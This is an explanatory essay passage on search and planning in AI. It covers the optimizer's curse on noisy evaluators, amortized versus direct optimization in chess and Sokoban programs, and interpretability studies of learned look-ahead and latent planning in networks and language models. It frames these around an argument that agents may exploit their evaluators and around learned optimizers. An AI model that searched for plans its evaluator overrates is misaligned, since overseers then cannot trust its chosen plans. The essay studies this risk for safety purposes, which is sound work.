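One example is a 20 by 20 grid with a number in each cell. A path runs from the top-left cell to the bottom-right, moving only right or down, and its score is the sum of the numbers in its cells. Every path makes 19 moves right and 19 down in some order, so there are 35,345,263,800 possible paths, a figure listed under *Central binomial coefficients* in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

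A method called *dynamic programming* finds the best path without going through them. Let w(i, j) be the number in row i and column j, and let B(i, j) be the highest total that any path can have on reaching that cell. The last move came either from above or from the left, so:

B(i, j) = w(i, j) + max( B(i−1, j), B(i, j−1) )

Cells on the top and left edges can be entered from only one direction. The program fills in B cell by cell from the top-left corner. After it has filled 400 cells and made 361 comparisons, the bottom-right cell holds the best total. The program then recovers the path by tracing its choices backwards. *Directed random growth models on the plane* (2007) uses the same kind of recursion to study random growth.

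This method examines only 400 items, yet it returns the exact argmax over 35 billion paths. So an agent that considers only a few plans may still be optimizing strongly. The three complete plans it considers may be the first three it thought of, or the best three from an exact comparison of billions.

The optimizer's curse also applies when a problem is broken into parts. Suppose every cell is really worth 1 and the numbers in the grid are noisy estimates from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. On a large grid of x by y cells, the highest path total is close to (√x + √y)², a formula that *Properties of the limit shape for some last passage growth models* (2011) credits to Rost. On an n by n grid, this is 4n, but every path is really worth about 2n, so the top path's estimated value is about double its true value.

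A 20-by-20 grid is too small to show the full effect, but with the usual correction for size, the winning path scores about 68. That score is too high by 4.7 times the standard deviation of the error in a single path's score. This is almost as large as the error expected for the highest-scoring of a million equally good plans with independent, normally distributed errors.

The shortcut works on the grid because what a path can still gain from a cell doesn't depend on how it got there. If it did, the program would need a separate total for each history that mattered. Ten yes-or-no facts about the past, such as whether Maria's friends are tired or her deposit is spent, could multiply the 400 entries by 1,024. Real plans have many such facts, so finding an exact argmax seldom takes this little computation.

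### When decomposition weakens the search

Most planners cut corners. The same noisy grid gives an idea of how much less they then select for error:

| How the planner picks a path | Cells scored | Average score of a path really worth 39 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 39 |
| Scores one of the two next cells at random, takes it if it scores at least 1, otherwise takes the other | about 33 | 51 |
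| Scores both next cells and takes the higher | about 66 | 56 |
| Finds the best path through the cell in row 10, column 10 | 220 | 65 |
| Finds the best path overall | 400 | 68 |

Stopping at a good-enough part reduces the overestimate from 29 points to 12. Choosing the better-looking cell and never going back reduces it to 17. If the cells differed in value, some of the extra score from a wider search would be real, and these planners would miss that gain.

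FF also commits early. It searches until it finds a situation with a lower estimated distance to the goal, moves there, and doesn't go back. This makes it fast, but it can reach a dead end, such as a Sokoban box pushed into a corner, and then a slower search has to start from scratch. FF can also achieve a goal too soon, as Maria would if she packed the kettle on Monday. Hoffmann and Nebel added a rule that discards branches where this seems to have happened.

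Subgoals fixed by habit reduce a planner's overestimate only slightly. A planner that always goes through row 10, column 10 rules out three quarters of the paths, yet its overestimate falls only from 29 points to 26, because it still optimizes fully on both sides of that cell. A fixed subgoal also excludes every plan that bypasses it, good or bad. For example, a planner with recipes only for trucks and planes will never send a box by sea. *Building and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language* describes a related failure, in which hierarchical planners miss a useful outline because they look for the shortest one.

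### Judging the parts or judging the whole

Local evaluators, which score subgoals, have clear advantages over an evaluator of whole plans. Some local checks are perfect, like those in the equation example, so search cannot exploit them. Others are imperfect but still easier than judging a whole plan. Maria can judge whether the wardrobe will fit in a van much better than how all of Saturday will go, and she finds out sooner if she was wrong. Local checks might also stop some of the plans that worry Turner and Baker. An argument that overwhelms its judge probably takes many steps to build, and an evaluator that approves only familiar steps, such as booking a van, makes such an argument hard to build.

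The curse also gets a little weaker. Suppose Maria picks the best-looking of ten equally good options at each of twenty steps, and the scores add up. She then overestimates the plan by 6.9 standard deviations of the error in its total score, compared with about 9.3 for scoring all 10^20 plans with independent errors. She scores only 200 options, but her plan is still the highest-scoring of the 10^20.

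However, a local evaluator doesn't account for anything outside its part. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) gives the example of a room with two exits. An agent that treats leaving the room as a separate task will take the nearest exit, even if its destination is on the other side of the building. Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* proves that a method for learning tasks in parts converges to policies of this kind, which are optimal for each subtask but not necessarily for the whole task.

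Searching harder within each part can make this worse, because the best-scoring way to finish one subtask may create problems for the others. If Maria judges "empty the flat" only by how soon the flat is empty, she should heap the boxes in the stairwell. An evaluator of the whole plan could penalize blocking the stairs. Using many evaluators also makes it more likely that at least one contains a serious error. If each of twenty evaluators has an independent 1 percent chance of containing one, the chance that at least one does is 18 percent.

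Local estimates can mislead even when each is correct by itself. Hoffmann and Nebel describe a small problem with two goals, each of which needs its own action plus a preparatory action they share. An earlier planner, HSP, estimates the number of actions for each goal separately and adds the results, which gives four when three are enough. FF gets three because it works out one solution for both goals. Mistakes like HSP's can waste a program's time, but in problems with exact rules the program can still check that the finished plan reaches the goal. Maria can't check her plan this way because moving house has no exact rules.

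Local evaluators are therefore more reliable when the parts barely interact and the checks are close to exact than when one part can harm another. Maria could judge the parts first and then check the assembled plan as a whole. If she checks only one plan, she isn't ranking anything, but if she keeps reworking the plan until a version passes, she selects for mistakes in the check. Suppose one assembled plan in a thousand is good, and the check passes every good plan but also one bad plan in a hundred. Then about ten of every eleven plans that pass will be bad.

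## Can search be compressed into a policy that no longer searches?

A planner that splits its problem into parts still has to compare options whenever a problem comes up. An experienced planner may not need to. Maria the mover, for example, takes the doors off a wardrobe without considering other options. Capable AI may mostly work this way too, comparing options during training instead. If so, much of Turner and Baker's critique wouldn't apply to it, since an agent that doesn't compare plans when it acts can't pick one for its inflated score. But somebody must first have solved enough similar problems.

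### Solving each problem or learning the solutions

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, calls agents that use direct search *direct optimizers* and agents that rely on amortized planning *amortized optimizers*. Let s be a problem, x a plan, and U(x; s) the score of that plan on that problem. For each problem, a direct optimizer computes:

x*(s) = argmax over x of U(x; s)

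An amortized optimizer starts from a set D of problems with known solutions. It has a function f, usually a neural network, whose output depends on a long list of adjustable numbers θ. Training picks one θ for the whole set:

θ* = argmin over θ of the average, over problems s in D, of L( f_θ(s), x*(s) )

Here L measures how far the network's answer is from the known solution. When the trained agent is given a new problem, it computes f_θ*(s) and acts on the result. That computation doesn't use U, so the agent has no scores to compare.

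Amortizing computation means spreading it out. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes a trained network that found compact descriptions of 1,024 handwritten digits in 0.4 milliseconds, while a standard optimizer took eight seconds to do equally well. A policy for a simulated humanoid robot chose its movements about a thousand times faster than an optimizer did. Amos cautions that this optimizer maximizes a value estimate that is itself a neural network, so it may well find movements that score highly but don't work on the robot.

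A network can be trained without first finding the best plan for any problem. Training can instead choose θ to maximize the average of U( f_θ(s); s ), so that the network learns from the scores of its own answers. However, training still favors answers that the evaluator overrates.

The two forms can also be combined. Amos calls a model *fully amortized* if it never uses U after training, and *semi-amortized* if it does, usually over several steps. Maria's planning would be semi-amortized if she started from her usual plan and adjusted it wherever the predicted day looked bad. A system can also check its quick answer and pass the problem to a slower solver if the answer fails, which is practical when checking takes little effort.

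### How AlphaZero turns search into habit

The best-known mixture is AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Starting from random play and knowing only the rules, it reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Its neural network has two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, and the value output estimates who will win. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes the training loop of a smaller program of the same kind:

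1. Before each move, the program explores several hundred imagined lines of play, a method called *Monte Carlo tree search*. At each point in a line, it follows the move a with the highest Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)). P(a) is the network's probability for the move, Q(a) is the average value found after it so far, N(a) counts how often the search has tried it, N counts all visits to the position, and c is a constant.
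2. When a line reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates its value. The program then updates the averages for every move along the line.
3. The program plays one of the moves it visited most and records what share of the visits each move received.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its policy output moves towards those shares and its value output towards the result of the game. The new network guides the next games.

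The formula in the first step keeps the search from just following the network. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and Braun sets c to 1.5. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.6 and another 0.05, and that after 100 visits the search has tried the first 80 times and the second once. The second term of the score is then 0.11 for the first move and 0.38 for the second. The search will prefer the second move to the first unless the second's average value is more than 0.26 lower.

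Suppose the network's favored move captures a pawn but allows a dangerous reply. The search finds the reply, lowers its estimate of the capture, and shifts to a quiet move that the network had given a probability of only 5 percent. If 640 of 800 visits go to the quiet move, 120 to the capture and 40 to other moves, the new training targets are 80, 15 and 5 percent. Training reduces the loss −Σ π(a) ln p(a), where π(a) is a move's share of the visits and p(a) is the network's probability for it. For a single position, the loss is smallest when p matches π.

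The network is too small to store a separate answer for every position, so it must learn features that many positions share. After enough similar examples, it gives the quiet move a high probability before any search. One pass through the network now does what previously took 800 imagined lines. The next search starts from this better guess and can use its visits to correct mistakes the network still makes. Braun notes that the network learns little from searches that mostly repeat its first preference. In 2.5 days, Braun's program explored an estimated 100 billion imagined lines, and training compressed what the network learned from them into 6.3 million adjustable numbers.

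### Chess with the search switched off

AlphaZero normally still searches when it plays after training. Researchers measure how much its network has learned from search by turning the search off and letting the network choose moves alone.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to compress a different searcher, the chess engine Stockfish. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single machine more than 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict the scores. The largest, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions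 were in its training data, so it couldn't have memorized most of the answers.

The paper calls such play searchless, which is true only if "search" means looking ahead. The program uses its network to score each legal move, about thirty on average, and plays the highest-scoring one. This is direct search one move deep, with a learned evaluator. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to output the best move directly. With equal amounts of data, these networks were about 250 rating points weaker, perhaps largely because they were trained only on best moves, while the others were also trained on scores for bad moves. But a network can play well without predicting how each move would turn out. In the same tournament, the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, played its most probable move each time and was rated 2292, against 2299 for the move-scoring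 transformer.

The transformer also had trouble finishing games. In a winning position, many moves scored close to 100 percent, and the program might start on one way of winning and then switch to another, because it had no record of the line it had been following. The researchers used Stockfish to choose among the network's top moves in such positions. So on a long problem, a policy that judges each step well may still fail to carry out a plan.

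Search still adds considerable strength. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76 percent and a 400-point lead means about 91 percent. The ratings below come from Ruoss and colleagues, Braun, and *CHSM8* (2026), which compares many recent chess networks. The AlphaZero and Leela ratings share a scale, but the other two rows each use their own.

| Program | Policy alone | With tree search |
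|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 (400 simulations) |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 (400 simulations) |
| Braun's program | 1658 | 2456 (100 searches), 3251 (100,000 searches) |
| ChessLFM | 1687 | 2001 (3 moves deep) |

Even a little search corrects many of the policy's mistakes in Braun's program. The first hundred searches per move add about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only about 140.

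Much of the gap between playing with and without search does not show up in puzzle scores. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports that a searchless transformer trained with a better loss can match AlphaZero with 400 simulations on puzzles. But in the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, their transformer rated 171 points below AlphaZero with search, although it solved almost as many puzzles. Each puzzle has one clearly winning line, while many positions in a full game have no move that stands out. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes a training method that raised a searchless network's puzzle accuracy by about one percentage point without making it measurably stronger at playing games.

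Policies have improved since 2024. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) credits a newer Leela network with grandmaster-level play from its policy alone. A better policy can also make up for a shallow search. *CHSM8* tested two networks that beat ChessLFM by 50 to 70 points even when ChessLFM searched and they didn't, and ChessLFM's search took 30 times as long per move as its policy alone. (Against Stockfish, the same two networks rated about 100 points below ChessLFM with search, so the comparison depends on the opponent.)

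In top-level computer chess, better networks have so far strengthened search without replacing it. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a new network design that added more than 100 rating points to Leela when it was running with search. Stockfish and Leela, which both search, were rated 3652 and 3444 in April 2026 on a list of chess engines cited in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

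### Planning during training and planning at the moment of decision

Turning off search may matter less outside board games. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) studied MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own world model instead of receiving the rules. The researchers trained it on eight tasks, including Ms. Pacman, Sokoban, Go on a small board and controlling simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the full program gets 100.

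With only one step of lookahead during training, and none afterwards, the median score was 46.7. Deeper search raised this to 68.5 when the program used it only to set the policy's targets, and to 66.7 when it used it only to choose actions during training. Doing both gave 90.3. Searching before each action after training added the last 9.7 points, though it mattered much more in Go and in Acrobot, where the program has to swing a two-part arm upright. Most of the benefit of search came from changing what the policy learned, both by correcting its choices and by leading it into more informative situations. Looking two steps ahead was enough to train a reasonable policy, even for Sokoban and Go.

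Hamrick and colleagues also found that performance collapsed when they replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the policy's probabilities. In Sokoban, trying all five actions and picking the one with the highest value was much worse than just following the policy. This happened even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned world model, so the fault lay in the value estimates. The researchers suggest that these estimates were least reliable for actions the policy rarely takes, because training had seldom covered them. Here extra search makes decisions worse through the optimizer's curse, as it did when strange plans with unreliable scores displaced Maria's good one.

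### Positions unlike the training data

Except in the puzzles, the situations in these tests were much like those in training. Even a new chess position can resemble millions of earlier ones. The counter-reply holds only if policies also work when the resemblance is weaker.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's best move. They removed every training position with an unusual set of pieces, such as three white queens, and then tested the network on such positions. It solved 54.7 percent of these puzzles, compared with 58.8 percent of ordinary ones. On more extreme positions, its ability to make legal moves generalized much better than its ability to choose good ones. With up to fifteen white knights on the board, it still made legal moves 90 percent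 of the time but found Stockfish's first choice only 2 percent of the time.

Chess960 changes the game less: it shuffles the starting order of the back-row pieces, which makes memorized openings useless, but the aim is still checkmate. The network rated 115 points above a weakened version of Stockfish in ordinary chess but 124 points below it in Chess960. Stockfish searches the same way whatever the starting position. Against opponents on Lichess, the network's ratings in the two games were nearly equal. Mészáros and colleagues suspect this is because people also rely on memorized patterns and lose some of their skill in Chess960.

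In Horde, one side has 36 pawns and no king, and the other wins by capturing every pawn. The network won 107 of 500 games and finished last in its tournament. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because it is built to pursue checkmate, so the researchers used a version whose programmers had added support for such variants. Direct search works for a new goal only if someone gives it a suitable evaluator.

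A policy can fail in rare situations even in ordinary chess. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's policy misses the winning move, usually a sacrifice. It most often plays a quiet move instead. Search would have put almost all its visits on the winning move. Playing safe is sensible in most positions, but the policy also does it where it is wrong.

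However, search doesn't guarantee good performance in unfamiliar environments. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pacman game and tested it on mazes of a different type. With its learned world model, up to 125 simulations per move helped very slightly, and more than that made it much worse. A perfect simulator helped more, especially after training on few mazes, but scores leveled off well below what training on the new mazes would have achieved, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations. The policy and value estimates guiding the search had also been learned from the old mazes, which may have limited the gains.

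### Problems that nobody has searched

Amortization is worthwhile when similar problems keep coming up. To train their largest network, Ruoss and colleagues first ran Stockfish for about a second and a half on each of 530 million positions. That much computation makes sense for a program that will choose hundreds of millions of moves, but not for somebody who needs only one. Amos finds that amortization works best on a limited range of problems, and that learned solvers often generalize badly. A project that nobody has attempted before has no earlier solutions to learn from.

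The parts of a new problem may still be familiar. After the opening, almost every chess game is new as a whole, but a policy can play it well one position at a time. A house move or a research project may also consist largely of familiar steps. But small failures add up over a long plan. A policy that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from mistakes will complete only about 13 percent of plans with two hundred steps. The policy also has to recognize which familiar step comes next, which may be the hard part of an unusual project.

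Millidge expects amortized optimization to have a firm limit. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best plan available, while an amortized one would only reproduce the pattern of solutions in its training data ever more closely. If none of those solutions is good enough, more computing power won't help. Millidge's example is asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment. The model has learned from today's texts, so a more accurate model would only better imitate what people now guess such a book would contain.

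A policy can surpass all its teachers. Mészáros and colleagues describe earlier work in which a transformer trained only to predict moves played better than any player in its data, because it averaged out individual mistakes and combined different players' strengths. In this case, though, the players' games already contained most of what the transformer needed.

Millidge also thinks amortized agents are probably safer, since their behavior should stay close to their training data. If the training solutions contain nothing dangerous, making the policy more accurate should make it safer. But designers who rely on the policy staying close to its training data can't also expect it to invent plans far outside that data.

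The counter-reply is right that an agent can solve a new problem without a new search if the problem is close enough to ones that it or its teachers have already worked through. For less similar problems, the game programs had to start again. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the same AlphaZero design learned chess, shogi and Go, but a network trained on chess can't play Go well. To master Go, the program repeated the whole loop, using search in millions of games. An agent with only one attempt at a new problem can also search, but it has to use an evaluator trained on other problems, as MuZero did in the unfamiliar mazes.

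## What do trained networks do inside when they seem to plan?

A chess program may still be searching after its tree search is switched off, because training might have built a search into the network itself, so that it compares moves and their consequences within a single pass. In that case a policy could suffer from the optimizer's curse even though nobody programmed it to rank anything. Researchers have therefore looked inside networks that play or write well without a planner. Finding candidate plans there, and something that scores them, would bear on premise 3.

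### Reading a plan and changing it

A network computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*, between its input and its output. A *probe* is a small separate model that learns to predict something from these activations, such as where an agent will be ten steps later. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not be using it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far ahead, even though the task needs no planning.

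To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its behavior changes. They can set some activations to zero, replace them with activations from a different input (*patching*), or add a pattern that stands for something else (*steering*).

The difference matters because planning-like behavior is easy to find. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to survive in a simulated arena with food, water and predators. The agents could see only nearby parts of the arena, and they had a memory but no built-in planner. They explored in widening loops and later returned by direct routes to places where they had found food, favoring those where they had eaten less. The researchers also used probes to look for an agent's past and future positions in its memory. All this evidence is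 observational, and the behavior might come from comparing several destinations or from a habit of returning to unfinished food.

### Routes that spread across a Sokoban board

The most detailed account of planning inside a network comes from the box-pushing game Sokoban. Two teams studied networks of the same design. These networks have a memory that carries over from one move to the next, and they learned from reward alone, without a planner or a simulator of the game. They rival MuZero, which has a planner, and they solve more boards when given extra time before the first move. Any method that takes many steps, including search, would explain the gain from extra time.

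The network's memory consists of 96 grids, called *channels*, each with one number for every square of the board. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from this memory which way the agent would next push a box off each square. Together, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five moves before starting, so the network used the extra time to improve its plan.

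Bush and colleagues then changed the decoded routes. On boards where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, they added the pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route at least 90 percent of the time. When they did the same to a box's route, the agent pushed the box along the long route 56 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the layer they changed. Random patterns of similar size worked at most 34 percent of the time. This is causal evidence that the agent acts on the decoded plans. The only evidence that it evaluates them comes from examples. In one, the decoded route follows an obvious path that turns out to be impossible, and a longer route replaces it.

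Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how such routes form by reading the network's weights. They found that 59 of the 96 channels store pieces of routes, and they named these *path channels*. Each belongs to one or more directions. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, its route appears as two high numbers in a down channel and two in a right channel. The network builds routes in four steps, which overlap in time:

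1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets on the board and raise the numbers on squares next to them. These are the ends of possible routes.
2. Other weights extend each piece of route by a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route mostly turns where it can't continue.
3. Obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels. The weights that extend routes also carry these negative numbers back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative develop.
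4. If two directions compete on the same square, each lowers the other's number. The stronger one soon suppresses its rival, a process called *winner-takes-all*.

Some of the channels store moves for much later. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the second box's direction in one of these long-term channels until the first box has passed. The winner-takes-all step doesn't affect long-term channels, so the network can keep both plans.

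To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues cleared what the path channels had stored from earlier moves and let the network recompute it from the current board. The share of boards it solved fell by 57.6 percentage points. Clearing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5 points. The number of channels accounts for little of this difference, because clearing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3 points.

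They also tested individual steps. On a board with two equally good routes for a box, right then down or down then right, both routes appear in the memory at first, and within two moves one has suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. They also multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend routes. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but with this change it solved a 40-by-40 board. The researchers found the same extension weights and winner-takes-all step in four other networks they trained separately.

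### How one route wins

The Sokoban network has candidates, at least in the form of competing pieces of route. Taufeeque and colleagues think it also has a learned *value function*, an estimate of how much reward each action will lead to. Targets supply positive numbers and obstacles negative ones, and the weights carry both along the routes. The winner-takes-all step then picks the direction with the higher number.

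These learned values differ from the reward used in training. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1 points, so a long route should have a lower value than a short one, but the numbers in the path channels don't get smaller as a route gets longer. Short routes generally win without the network measuring their length, because they connect a box to a target sooner and the first route to connect suppresses the others. The researchers used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. In the example with two equal routes, a slight bias in the weights toward going down breaks the tie.

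Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they found a learned optimizer of the kind Hubinger and his co-authors described in theory. That conclusion seems fair if competition between routes counts as search. However, Hubinger's definition requires an objective explicitly represented inside the system, and here the same number both records that a box will go right and determines whether that move is chosen over the alternatives. The network also has a separate output that estimates future reward, probably by counting the active squares in the path channels, but the winner-takes-all step is what chooses between routes.

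This result is mixed evidence for the argument about evaluator exploitation. Training produced a comparison between rival plans even though nobody designed one in, which supports premise 3. A route can also win for a reason unrelated to its quality, such as a head start. But the network compares only a few pieces of route at a time, and such a mistake adds some extra steps. Nothing in the process resembles a search through strange plans for the one with the most inflated score.

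Sokoban also suits such a mechanism unusually well, because a push affects only neighboring squares and the network's memory is a map of the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simplified Pacman game and in a network without this kind of memory. They leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in a general environment.

### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is harder to lay out as a set of routes, since one move can change what every other piece can do. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy network with the tree search switched off. The network is a transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine which squares affect its choice of move.

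The team collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, since looking ahead should matter most in these. They made a small change to each board, selected to strongly affect the network's choice but barely affect the weaker network's. Then they ran the network on the original board and replaced its activations with those from the changed board, one square at a time.

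As expected, the square where the next move lands mattered, and so did the square where the player's following move would land after the opponent's reply. Patching that second square in layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct move, on average, by enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Measured in log odds, patching the most sensitive of the remaining squares had less than a third of that effect.

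Two more tests support this. The network's attention heads pass information between squares, and one of them often sends information from the landing square of the later move to that of the immediate move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing this single connection, out of about 1.5 million, had an effect large enough that a 50 percent probability of the correct move would fall to 18 percent or less. A probe could also read where the later move would land with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent when applied to a copy of the network with random weights.

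The causal evidence for look-ahead is good, at least in difficult tactical positions. But looking ahead along one line of play isn't the same as comparing several. A player who sees that a sacrifice leads to checkmate can play it without considering other lines. Jenner and colleagues say they didn't test whether the network compares lines.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested whether the network compares alternative continuations. Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good continuations, each of which the network chose with a probability of about one half. Patching the square where one continuation began made the network more likely to choose the other. Patching only the square of the player's second move in that continuation often had the same effect. Cruz also found weak traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both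 sides' moves.

This is the closest anyone has come to finding that the chess network compares whole lines, but it has a simpler explanation. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so anything that lowers the probability of one move raises the probability of others. The effect of the later square is more informative because it shows that, for both continuations, the network's support for a move depends on what could follow. Yet each move could gain support from its own future without any part of the network comparing the two futures. Cruz also concedes that the experiments can't definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

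### A chess policy that doesn't follow its own evaluator

Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, has both a policy and an evaluator, which is its value output. Researchers can therefore use puzzles in which the policy misses a winning sacrifice to test whether the policy's move preferences match the evaluator's assessments.

Sandmann and colleagues found that in these puzzles the network had often reached the winning move partway through its layers. They used the logit lens, which shows what the network would play if the remaining layers added nothing. In one position, the early layers favor greedy captures, a middle layer favors checks, and the correct knight sacrifice appears only in the final output. In the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues call *forgotten*, the correct move ranks first in an intermediate layer, but a later layer overrides it.

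The look-ahead still works in these puzzles. When the researchers repeated Jenner's tests, the later move's square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify the later move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles the network solved. In 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last step of the last layer.

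That layer still helps the policy play well, since removing it lowered the policy's tournament rating from 2268 to 1670. The later layers tend to increase the weight on safe play. To test whether this caution caused the override, the researchers steered the network's activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had previously solved. This is causal evidence that caution produces much of the override, though the tests covered only one network and the researchers can't say exactly how the network implements the caution.

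In 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the value output estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy chose, so it would have picked the better of the two. The policy does not receive these estimates. It chooses a move in a single pass over the current position, whereas the researchers got the estimates by playing each move and running the network on the resulting position. In the full program, the tree search combines the policy with value estimates of later positions.

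So finding an evaluator in an agent doesn't show that the agent chooses whatever the evaluator rates highest. Turner and Baker's critique applies to agents that do choose this way. Leela's policy by itself picks moves without using the value output, so it can't be misled when that output overrates a position, but it also misses wins that the value output would have recognized. The 97.0 percent figure doesn't show that following the evaluator is generally better, because Sandmann and colleagues selected positions in which the policy fails. MuZero did worse at Sokoban when it followed its value estimates.

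A network can compute a good plan and then do something else. When inspecting AI systems for dangerous planning, neither observing a network's behavior nor finding a planning mechanism inside it is enough to predict what it will do.

### Do language models plan their rhymes?

A language model writes one token at a time, and any plan it doesn't write down has to exist in its activations. Planning this way is called *latent planning*. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the last word of the second line has to rhyme and also fit the words before it. A model could write most of the line and then look for a rhyme, or choose the rhyme early and write towards it.

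In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. They gave it a line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", and it answered with a line that ended in "rabbit". Their method breaks activations down into *features*, patterns that often correspond to a recognizable concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the next line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" made the model write a line that ended in "green". When the researchers tried adding words in this way on 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70 percent of the time.

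This is causal evidence that the model plans, in the limited sense that it chooses a last word that shapes the words before it. "Rabbit" and "habit" look like two candidates, but the experiment didn't identify a mechanism that predicts how each would work out and scores the results. The rhyme activates both words, and the context may simply favor one. Using this method, the team found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined.

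Hanna and Ameisen based a definition of planning on this experiment. By their definition, a model plans a word if an internal representation of the word causes the model to produce it later and to prepare for it in the text that comes before. They looked for both effects in five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

The simplest task needs a plan only two words long. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an accountant", so it has to choose "an" based on a noun it hasn't written yet. The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was correct. Removing the features for the planned noun made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying those features by five fixed many of the failures. The same changes hardly affected cases where "a" was correct, presumably because a model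 can get those right by always choosing the more common word.

Hanna and Ameisen also found that the feature for "accountant" raises the probability of "an" mostly through features that select the article. When they changed the "accountant" feature but held the model's other features fixed, the effect was much weaker.

The same models showed less evidence of planning in couplets. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. This is a substantial effect, since the best model normally rhymed only about 60 percent of the time. But the models carried the new rhyme forward without writing towards it, as the words in between didn't lead up to it any better than the original words did. The researchers only occasionally found a feature for a specific upcoming word, such as "night", that helped produce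 a short phrase like "in the night".

So latent planning grows with scale in these models, but unevenly across tasks. A model may plan ahead to choose between "a" and "an" but not to rhyme a couplet, using separate mechanisms for different tasks. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model learns such a mechanism only where the task is common enough to justify it and simpler methods no longer help. Ordinary training also weakens the pressure to plan. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the model can predict "accountant" next without having planned it. Training in which a model must continue from its own mistakes, such as reinforcement learning on its own outputs, may encourage more planning. Recent models get a great deal of such training, so results from models with up to 14 billion parameters may understate how much current models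 plan.

### Information that a model stores but doesn't use

A larger model doesn't necessarily plan more, even if it holds more information about what is coming. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. They tested three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. In all three families, the rhyme signal was stronger in larger models.

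Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break switched the second line to the other rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, although the probes had easily decoded the rhyme there. They had to patch the last word of the first line to change the rhyme in those models.

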